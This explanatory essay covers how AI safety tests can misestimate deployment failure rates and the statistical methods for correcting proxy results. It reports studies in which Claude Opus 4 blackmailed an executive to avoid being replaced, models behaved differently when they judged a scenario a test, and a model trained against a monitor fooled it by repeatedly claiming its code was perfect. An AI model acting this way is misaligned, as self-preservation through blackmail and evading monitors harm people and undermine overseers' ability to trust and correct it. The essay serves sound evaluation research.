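
Language models can often tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could do this much better than chance, though not as well as people. OpenAI later found that GPT-5.2 correctly classified nearly all of the company's traditional tests as tests.

This can cause a conditional shift, because the same recorded prompt can lead to different behaviour depending on whether the model treats it as real. Let q be the probability that the model treats a given prompt as real. Then

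failure rate = q × (failure rate when it treats the prompt as real) + (1 − q) × (failure rate when it treats the prompt as a test)

Evaluators record the prompt but usually not q, which may be low in the test and high in deployment.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. In the formula, if the model fails 5% of the time whether or not it recognises the test, the failure rate is 5% for any value of q, and the proxy bias is zero even if the model recognises every test. Similarly, a student who knows that an arithmetic problem comes from an exam will usually give the same answer as at home. An evaluator therefore has to measure the model's behaviour as well as whether it recognises the test.

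The best-known evidence on behaviour comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), which made Claude Opus 4 an email agent at a fictional company. The model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. The researchers blocked the more ethical ways out, for instance by making the rest of the board unreachable. The model blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, and in 86% when it had no such goal.

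The researchers then added a notice telling the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should first work out which. They ran this version 500 times.

| What Claude Opus 4 concluded | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | not reported |

If the model's conclusion about whether the situation was real caused the difference in behaviour, the test would badly underestimate the danger. The model blackmailed the executive in about 19% of the runs in which it reached a conclusion. If it judged the same situation real 95% of the time in deployment, the rate would be about 53%.

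But the researchers did not choose what the model concluded in each run, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. For example, the model might have been more likely to call the scenario real in runs where it was already inclined towards blackmail. Anthropic also warns that its conclusions about this experiment are uncertain because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its actions.

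Even when the model decided that the scenario was real, it blackmailed the executive much less often than it did without the notice (86% or 96%). Being asked to think about evaluations may have made it more cautious whatever it concluded. If so, the runs labelled "real" are also a poor guide to behaviour in deployment.

A model that notices something artificial might also behave worse. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude treated the blackmail prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a related scenario when the AI character had a name other than Claude. In the original blackmail experiments, the character was called Alex. An artificial test can therefore bias the estimate in either direction, so an evaluator can't assume that the model misbehaves more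 often in deployment than in the test.

An evaluator can ask a separate copy of the model whether each record comes from a test. If it can't tell, recognition is unlikely to explain much of the proxy bias, unless the model conceals what it has noticed. If it can tell, the evaluator still needs an experiment to find out whether recognition affects behaviour. One option is to add or remove clues at random, such as an exam-style question or an implausibly convenient email, while keeping the model's choice the same. A change in the failure rate would show that the clues affect behaviour. Confirming that the altered test matches deployment would still require deployment outcomes, and none were available in this case because Anthropic knew of no real instance of this kind of blackmail.

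### The developer has trained on the test

When a developer finds a failure in a test, the quickest fix is to train the model on similar examples. This will usually improve the score, but whether the model's behavior in deployment improves as much depends on what it learned.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried to fix the blackmail problem by training Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They used three honeypots, which are tests that give the model a tempting chance to misbehave. One was the blackmail scenario, and in the other two the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

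| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model doesn't misbehave | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

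The models in the last two rows have almost the same score, but they are not equally safe. Training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained to give advice did better on those audits, although its training examples looked much less like the honeypots. In those examples a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so it is unlikely to have improved its score by memorising what to do in a honeypot.

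Anthropic saw the same problem in models it released. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from the honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic had not trained on honeypots.

A low blackmail score also doesn't measure failures outside the blackmail scenario. In a 2026 update to its work on agentic misalignment, Anthropic describes four other failures in high-stakes simulations. AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

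Training on the test is especially damaging to forecasts based on earlier models. Suppose earlier models misbehaved in 20% of honeypots and 0.02% of real tasks. A developer who assumes that the ratio stays the same would take a new model's score of 1% to mean a real rate of 0.001%. If the training fixed only the honeypots, the real rate would still be about 0.02%, or 20 times the forecast. Even a long record of earlier models would not prevent this error, because the training changed the ratio.

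Comparing prompts wouldn't reveal this, because neither the test nor deployment has changed. The evaluator has to find out what the developer trained on and run a test the developer did not use. Outside evaluators can find out about the training only if the developer is willing to tell them. Training on examples close to a test isn't always a mistake, though. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular trick for getting round a model's safeguards, where the test covers most of what the developer wants to fix.

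### Tests kept out of training can fail too

Developers try to avoid this problem by keeping some tests out of training. Experiments in 2026 show that this may not be enough. Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on programming tasks where it could cheat by writing in the answers that the visible test expected. The model earned a reward for passing and lost some of it when a monitor found its work suspicious. The researchers then checked whether other monitors, not used in training, could still tell cheating from honest work.

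Some of the monitors were language models that read the program and sometimes the reasoning behind it. Others were probes, simple classifiers that check a network's internal activity for signs of deception. The researchers got the probes' readings by running the trained model's text through an unchanged copy of the original network, so any loss in the probes' accuracy came from changes in what the model wrote.

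Training against a probe made the language-model monitors worse at separating cheating from honest work, and training against a weak language-model monitor made the probes worse. In one run, the model learned to fool a weak monitor by stating hundreds of times that its code was perfect. A much stronger monitor, which the researchers had not used in training, then rated honest programs as suspicious too. Given a random pair of one honest and one dishonest program, it would have picked the dishonest one 81% of the time, down from 99.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

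Not all the results were bad. Training against a strong monitor made most of the other monitors more accurate, and strong monitors were very hard to fool. In some runs a monitor gave the model's cheating lower suspicion scores than before, but still higher ones than its honest work, so an evaluator could have made the monitor useful again by lowering its alarm threshold. The researchers used one small model and one kind of task, and many of their estimates were imprecise. The pairs of monitors that fail together may well be different for larger models.

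The experiments still undermine the common assumption that a test is independent because nobody trained on it. A developer can check whether this assumption holds for a held-out monitor by applying the monitor several times during training to examples whose correct labels the developer knows. The developer then has to avoid using the results to choose between versions of the model, because that would gradually turn the monitor into another training target.

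### Closeness can expire

A test that resembles deployment can stop resembling it when people start using the model differently. Before Claude 4, Anthropic's safety training consisted mostly of conversations in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues say that this was enough while people mainly used the models for chat, but not once they used them as agents that could send emails or run programs. A suite of chat tests would likewise have gone from being a good proxy to leaving out a large and risky part of deployment.

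The change can also happen within one kind of use. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI found that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Sycophancy does more harm in those conversations than in a request to fix a spreadsheet, so even if OpenAI had measured sycophancy on the previous year's conversations, it would have understated the problem.

Products also change after testing. By the time NPR published its story, Anthropic had updated Claude's default instructions on the web to improve its answers to people asking for voting advice, and Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. The October error rates may therefore not have applied on election day in November.

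Publishing a test can also make it less reliable. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that this training couldn't have included it. Later models may have been trained on the scenario, the results and thousands of comments about them. They could recognise the test or have learned the expected answer even if their developers never deliberately trained them on it.

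An evaluator can detect some of this by regularly comparing recent deployment prompts with those in the test. The comparison would reveal a growing share of personal or agentic requests long before anyone had measured a failure rate. It would miss a change in the product's default instructions or anything the model had learned about the test. To detect those, the evaluator needs a dated record of each version of the product and its training, and new scenarios that no developer has seen.

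## How can proxy results be used while limiting the harm from a bad proxy?

An evaluator who doubts a proxy can still use it by giving its results less weight, measuring its errors and subtracting them, or using only its ranking of models. The evaluator can also leave the estimate unchanged and calculate how wrong the proxy would have to be to change the decision. Most of these methods need some data from deployment, and several can fail without any visible sign.

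### Giving the proxy less weight

Clinical researchers who borrow from earlier trials often use a *power prior*. It starts from the *likelihood*, L, which is the probability of the observed results for each possible failure rate θ. The researcher raises the likelihood of the outside data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

probability of θ after seeing the data ∝ L(θ; live data) × L(θ; proxy data)^a₀ × initial prior

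The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Setting a₀ to 1 pools the two datasets, and setting it to 0 ignores the proxy.

For a failure rate, uncertainty can be described by a *beta distribution*, Beta(a, b), which has an average of a/(a + b). An evaluator who starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely, adds the number of failures to a and the number of other responses to b. Each proxy response adds a₀ instead of 1. Suppose the 400 live conversations from the earlier example contain eight failures, the 10,000 proxy conversations contain 100, and the true rate in deployment is 2%.

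| Discount a₀ | Resulting distribution | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(9, 393) | 2.24% | 1.0% to 3.9% |
| 0.1 | Beta(19, 1,383) | 1.36% | 0.8% to 2.0% |
| 1 | Beta(109, 10,293) | 1.05% | 0.9% to 1.3% |

Even with a discount of 0.1, the proxy counts as 1,000 conversations against 400 live ones. Over many repeated samples, and ignoring the initial prior, the typical error would be about 0.75 percentage points, slightly worse than the 0.70 from the live data alone. The best discount for this proxy is about 0.02, which gives an error of 0.57 points. If the proxy were perfect, the same discount would give an error of 0.47 points, compared with 0.14 from full pooling. The evaluator has to choose a discount without knowing how accurate the proxy is.

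Without live data, discounting the proxy results with a power prior widens the interval but doesn't move its centre towards the true rate. With a₀ = 0.1, for example, the estimate is 1.1% and the interval runs from about 0.55% to 1.8%.

A *robust mixture prior* lets the live data decide how much the proxy counts:

prior = (1 − ε) × informative prior + ε × vague prior

The informative part comes from the outside data, and ε is the initial probability that this data does not help predict the live results. The evaluator updates the weights of the two parts according to how well each predicted the live results. In the table, the informative part is the proxy data discounted to a tenth, the vague part is Beta(1, 1), and ε is 0.2, so the informative part starts with a weight of 80%.

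| Failures in 400 live conversations | Live failure rate | Final weight on the proxy part | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0% | 99% | 1.4% |
| 14 | 3.5% | 63% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 1% | 5.2% |

The mixture almost completely drops the proxy when the live rate is five times as high, but when the live rate is only twice as high, the weight on the proxy rises from 80% to 99%. This happens because the vague part spreads its probability over every rate from 0% to 100%. Exactly eight failures therefore had a probability of only 0.25% under the vague part, compared with 4.8% under the proxy part. With a vague part concentrated on low rates, such as Beta(1, 49), the final weight on the proxy would be 81%. The choice of vague part therefore affects how much protection the method gives.

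*Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (Huang, Lee and He, 2026) makes the same point about both ε and the vague part. It also criticises these methods for summarising the match between two datasets in one or a few numbers. For example, a low a₀ could reflect covariate shift, which reweighting can fix, or conditional shift, which it can't.

One alternative is a neural network trained on simulated pairs of datasets with many kinds of mismatch. In the harder simulations, where the outcomes had shifted, its bias was up to five times lower than that of the best standard method. On data from two groups of people with mild memory and thinking problems, who developed dementia at different rates, its estimate came close to the later group's true level of risk. But the network's answers are only valid for the kinds of mismatch in its training simulations.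 To use it on safety tests, someone would have to anticipate and simulate problems such as a broken tool or a model that recognises tests.

The US Food and Drug Administration published guidance in 2023 on trials with outside control groups. According to Huang, Lee and He, reporting responsibly, as the agency requires, typically means repeating the analysis with several priors and discounts. An AI developer could do this by publishing every row of the first table instead of choosing one. Readers would then see that the estimate halves as a₀ goes from 0 to 1, and that most of the drop occurs by 0.1.

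### Measuring a cheap grader's errors

A developer with access to live traffic can have an automated grader read 100,000 conversations, but may only be able to pay people to label 400. *Prediction-powered inference*, a method from 2023, uses the 400 labels to correct the grader. For N conversations with only a prediction and n conversations with both a prediction and a human label,

estimate = average prediction on the N conversations + average of (label − prediction) on the n conversations

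Suppose the grader flags 2.6% of the 100,000 conversations. In the labelled sample, it flags 11 conversations (2.75%) and people find 8 failures (2%). The correction is −0.75 percentage points, so the estimate is 1.85%.

The estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, as long as the labelled conversations are a random sample from deployment. The labels and predictions are about the same conversations, so a sample with unusually many failures will usually have unusually many flags too, and much of the chance variation cancels out. In the earlier case, correcting a proxy by the difference between two results gained nothing because the proxy and live samples were independent.

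If the grader makes too many mistakes, it adds more noise than it removes. The *tuned* version therefore multiplies its contribution by a number λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (average prediction on the N conversations − average prediction on the n conversations)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 gives the human labels alone. The value with the smallest variance is

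λ = Cov(label, prediction) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(prediction)]

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the labels and predictions rise and fall together. The table gives the typical error in percentage points for a true failure rate of 2%, with 400 labels and 100,000 predictions.

| Grader | Labels alone | Original method | Tuned method, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of failures, wrongly flags 1% of other conversations | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
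| Catches 80% of failures, wrongly flags 3% of other conversations | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

With the second grader, the original method is less accurate than using the 400 labels alone. The best λ avoids this, but the evaluator has to estimate it, usually from the same labels. If the labels and predictions are normally distributed and the number of predictions is unlimited, estimating λ from n labels multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − 3). The tuned method is then more accurate than the labels alone only if the correlation between the grader's predictions and the labels is above 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.05 for 400 labels, which almost any grader would exceed, but 0.24 for 20 labels.

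Rare failures don't follow a bell curve, and they cause worse problems. Suppose the evaluator has only 50 labels and uses the first grader, which is wrong about 1.4% of conversations. The grader and the human labels will agree on all 50 about half the time. The measured correction is then zero, and so is its estimated error. With the original method, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.5% to 2.7%, which misses the true rate of 2%. In addition, 36% of samples of 50 contain no failures. The tuned method then estimates λ as zero and the failure rate as 0%, with no apparent uncertainty.

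Prediction-powered inference needs many unlabelled live conversations and a random sample of labelled ones. An evaluator who took the labels from a test suite would measure the grader's errors on that suite rather than in deployment. If the grader missed more failures in long conversations, and the test conversations were all short, the correction would be too small.

### Undoing a known skew

Evaluators often deliberately fill a test with the requests most likely to cause harm. If they know how far this changed the mix, they can undo it by *importance weighting*, which multiplies each result by

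weight = share of deployment conversations of this kind / share of test conversations of this kind

and then takes the average. Suppose 1% of deployment requests are dangerous, and the model fails on 5% of those and on none of the others.

| Kind of request | Share of deployment | Test conversations | Weight | Failures in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1% | 500 | 0.02 | 25 |
| Other | 99% | 500 | 1.98 | 0 |

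The raw failure rate in the test is 2.5%. The weighted rate is 25 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.05%, which is correct. Its typical error is about a fifth of the rate, and an evaluator would need about 50,000 randomly chosen conversations to match that precision. The reduction in sample size depends on the evaluator being right about where failures happen. A single failure among the other requests would raise the estimate to about 0.25%, because each of those conversations counts 99 times as much as a dangerous one.

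The method doesn't work if deployment contains something the test never samples. Suppose another 1% of deployment conversations involve an agent making payments, and the model fails in 10% of them. The weight for payments would be 1% divided by zero, so the weighted estimate omits these conversations and stays at 0.05%, although the true failure rate is now 0.15%. The error can't be detected from the test results.

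Including one payment conversation among the 1,000 hardly helps. That conversation would get a weight of 10, so the estimate would be 0.05% nine times out of ten and 1.05% the rest of the time. These average to the right answer, but no single test would come close to it. The evaluator needs to test a reasonable number of conversations of every important kind and to know the true mix in deployment. The evaluator can estimate that mix from unlabelled prompts to the current model, so importance weighting is one of the few corrections available before release, although it can't fix conditional shift.

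### Failures too rare to sample

Importance weighting also works on a model's responses. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if someone repeats it thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several small models 313 harmful requests. When they answered each request once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they answered each request 10,000 times, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

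Taking 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so the researchers sampled from a deliberately less safe version of the model and corrected for the difference:

estimated chance of harm = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The real model's chance of giving a harmful response can be estimated from responses by a less safe version. A judge decides which responses are harmful, and each harmful one is weighted by the probability that the real model gives it divided by the probability that the less safe version gives it. If the real model is a thousand times less likely than the less safe version to give a harmful response, that response counts for a thousandth. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 were enough to estimate a chance of about one in 10,000.

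This version has the same weakness, because the less safe model must be able to produce every harmful answer the real model could. Angell and colleagues guarantee this by mixing in some of the real model. The method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on a judge that can make mistakes.

More importantly, it gives the chance of harm for only one exact wording of a request. When the researchers had another model reword the requests without trying to trick the target, the chance often changed by several orders of magnitude. For the model Phi-4, rewording a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the chance of harm from about one in a million to 19%. To estimate the rate of harm in deployment, an evaluator still has to know how people will phrase their requests.

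Cheaper tests also benefit from sampling each prompt many times. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) used about 90 safety prompts and found that models with similar scores on a few responses per prompt could have substantially different failure rates over many responses. Failures included gibberish, so not all of them were harmful. Broadwater assumes that responses are independent, and notes that the results will look too precise if that assumption is wrong.

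A test might have 1,000 prompts and a deployment billions, so the test may miss the worst prompts even if it measures each of its own precisely. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst prompts in the test to the worst in deployment. They estimate each prompt's chance, p, of producing the harmful behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

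One study used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. Most of these prompts were attempts to get instructions for making dangerous substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts, was too low 72% of the time.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and their experiments guaranteed this by splitting one set of generated prompts. Angell and colleagues did the same with their rewordings. These results show that an evaluator can extrapolate from a small sample to a large one, but not that it is safe to extrapolate from one kind of prompt to another.

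Importance sampling can fail completely for extremely rare outputs. The method searches for inputs that trigger a rare output and reweights them to estimate the output's probability. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) posed the problem of estimating probabilities too small for ordinary sampling. In its experiments on small models, importance sampling worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal scores. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, the search often found no trigger, so the estimate was exactly zero.

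One proposed method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event could become six steps with a one-in-ten chance each. At each step, the program keeps the model's internal states that are closest to producing the rare output and generates new ones near them. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized equally, this method beat the best existing one on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator therefore has to decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate before choosing a method. The experiments predicted single words from tiny models, so nobody knows whether the ranking of methods holds for a chatbot's behaviour.

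### Borrowing from earlier models' results

Earlier models' scores can also reduce the number of tests a new model needs. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) relies on models' tendency to fail on the same questions. If earlier models almost always got questions 12 and 87 both right or both wrong, then a new model's result on question 12 is strong evidence of how it would do on question 87.

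ProEval expresses this as a *Gaussian process*, a prior over all the scores at once. For each question, the prior's average is the average score of the earlier models. For each pair of questions, its covariance is how closely the earlier models' scores moved together. The program then works as follows:

1. It picks the question whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty about the overall score.
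2. It tests the new model on that question.
3. It updates its prediction for every other question.
4. After as many rounds as the budget allows, it averages the predictions over the whole benchmark.

The experiments covered 16 models and nine benchmarks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer questions than other methods to get within one percentage point of the score on the full benchmark. The table gives the error in percentage points after testing 1% of each benchmark listed (7 to 16 questions). The random-sampling figures are averages over five runs.

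| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Flash, random questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ProEval | GPT-3.5 Turbo, random questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo, ProEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (safety ratings) | 10.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 5.3 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| MMLU (law questions) | 6.3 | 0.6 | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 6.2 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 5.8 |
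| SVAMP (school maths) | 6.5 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| ToxicChat (toxic prompts) | 6.4 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is much older than most of the other models and makes different mistakes. For this model, borrowing led to negative transfer on four of the seven benchmarks, where it did worse than a few random questions.

Huang and colleagues try to prevent this by grouping models that make similar mistakes on other benchmarks, then forming the new model's prior only from earlier models in its group. If the group has fewer than three models, ProEval gives no estimate. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, a prior from a badly chosen pair of models could have 100 times the error of one from a well-chosen pair.

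The researchers compared several screens in 78 cases, each with one target model and one benchmark.

| Earlier models used | Cases with an estimate | Mean error (points) | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group, never abstaining | 78 | 3.94 | 1.25 |
| Same group, abstaining if there are fewer than three | 61 | 2.74 | 1.09 |
| All of them | 78 | 2.77 | 1.31 |
| All of them, abstaining unless the target's answers correlate at 0.7 or more with some earlier model's | 36 | 1.70 | 1.20 |

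The recommended second method has almost the same mean error as using every earlier model with no screen. The comparison favours the screen because it leaves out 17 hard cases in which the clustering method had a mean error of about 8 points. Without abstention, clustering had a higher mean error than no screen, though its median error was slightly lower. Abstaining in some cases seems to have helped more than choosing which earlier models to use. The strictest abstention rule had the lowest mean error, but it gave no answer in more than half the cases.

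The researchers also prove that the estimate is unbiased if all the models' scores come from one common distribution. Their limit on the error is only informative if there are many more earlier models than questions, but the experiments had at most 15 earlier models and at least 700 questions. ProEval still did well in practice, but the theorem gives little assurance that the estimate will be accurate when a new model is unusual.

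ProEval estimates a benchmark score, not a failure rate in deployment. On its safety benchmarks, the models acted as graders, and the score measured how often they disagreed with people about what was unsafe. A perfect estimate of that score would leave the proxy bias unchanged, even if the benchmark contained real conversations. Accuracy to within one percentage point is also too coarse for rare failures. OpenAI measured a harassment rate of 0.063% for GPT-5.4, so an estimate within one percentage point could be more than 16 times the measured rate.

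### Borrowing only the order of models

A developer choosing which of several models to release may not need a failure rate. In *Hedging on the Frontier*, Wegel, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) study what a learner can gain from assuming only *weak monotonicity*, which means that if one model does at least as well as another on every benchmark, it also does at least as well on the target.

Suppose three models have these failure rates on two tests.

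| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% |
| B | 4% | 7% |
| C | 6% | 3% |

Model A beats B on both tests, so the developer can drop B. The assumption gives no reason to prefer A to C. Both are on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of models that no other model beats on both tests, and the developer needs live data to choose between them. The tests still help, because the developer can use all the live data to compare two models instead of three.

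Adding tests makes the assumption weaker, and therefore safer but less useful, because fewer models beat another on every test. If ten tests ranked models in completely unrelated ways, one model would beat the other on all ten in only about one in 500 pairs.

Wegel and colleagues tested the assumption that a model at least as good as another on every benchmark is also at least as good on the target. They used three benchmarks at a time to predict another in two large collections of results, and found that the assumption was nearly but not exactly true. They measure a violation by how much worse the first model can be on the target. They also give a method with a fallback guarantee for when violations are large. Their theory assumes that the benchmark scores are known exactly, so a developer with small tests should ignore slight differences in score.

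In OpenAI's results, the deception rate fell on two of the five proxy tests and rose on three when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1. Deception fell in live traffic, so the three tests that showed a rise were wrong, and weak monotonicity would have avoided their error by giving no verdict. But at the same release, both replayed conversations and selected prompts wrongly predicted a fall in disallowed sexual content, so agreement between proxies doesn't protect against an error they share.

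### How wrong would the proxy have to be?

A developer with no live data can still do a *sensitivity analysis*, which calculates how large the proxy bias would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the developer will release a model only if its failure rate is below 2%. The model fails in 100 of 10,000 proxy conversations, so the 95% upper limit on the proxy rate is about 1.2%. At that limit, the conclusion holds if the deployment rate is less than 0.8 percentage points above the proxy rate, or less than about 1.7 times the proxy rate.

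The developer can compare the safety margin with the record of similar tests. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's replays underestimated the live rate by more than a factor of two in five of 20 categories, so a margin of 1.7 would have been too small in at least those five. If the upper limit on the proxy rate had been 0.1%, the margin would have been a factor of 20, and only an error about as large as the one for calculator hacking, the worst in that study, would have overturned the conclusion.

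Without a record, the developer can ask what kind of hidden difference between the proxy and deployment would be enough to change the conclusion. Gordon and Schuler do this for trials that borrow outside control patients. They model the bias as the effect of an unmeasured factor, such as how ill the patients were. The analyst states how strongly that factor could affect the outcome and how much it could differ between the two groups, calculates the largest bias that could result, and checks whether the treatment would still appear to work.

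For a failure rate and a single hidden factor that is either present or absent, the arithmetic is simple:

shortfall in the proxy rate = (share of deployment with the factor − share of the test with it) × increase in the failure rate it causes

If users who push back raise the chance of failure by ten percentage points, they would have to be eight points more common in deployment than in the test to cause a shortfall of 0.8 points. That is easy to believe if every test conversation stops after one reply. A factor that raises the chance of failure by only one point would have to be 80 points more common, which is much harder to believe.

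Drug regulators often ask for this kind of check when the data can't support an assumption. *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers deal with patients who leave a trial early. The usual analysis assumes that their missing results can be predicted from those already collected. A more pessimistic analysis assumes that they lost all the benefit of the treatment as soon as they left. If the drug still appears to work, the conclusion doesn't depend on the usual assumption. A safety evaluator could similarly assume that the model fails on untested kinds of request as often as it fails on the kind it handled worst in the test.

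A sensitivity analysis makes the assumption explicit but can't show whether it is true, so someone still has to decide how large a bias is plausible. As with the choice of outside control patients, the developer should commit to an answer and give reasons for it before seeing the test results.
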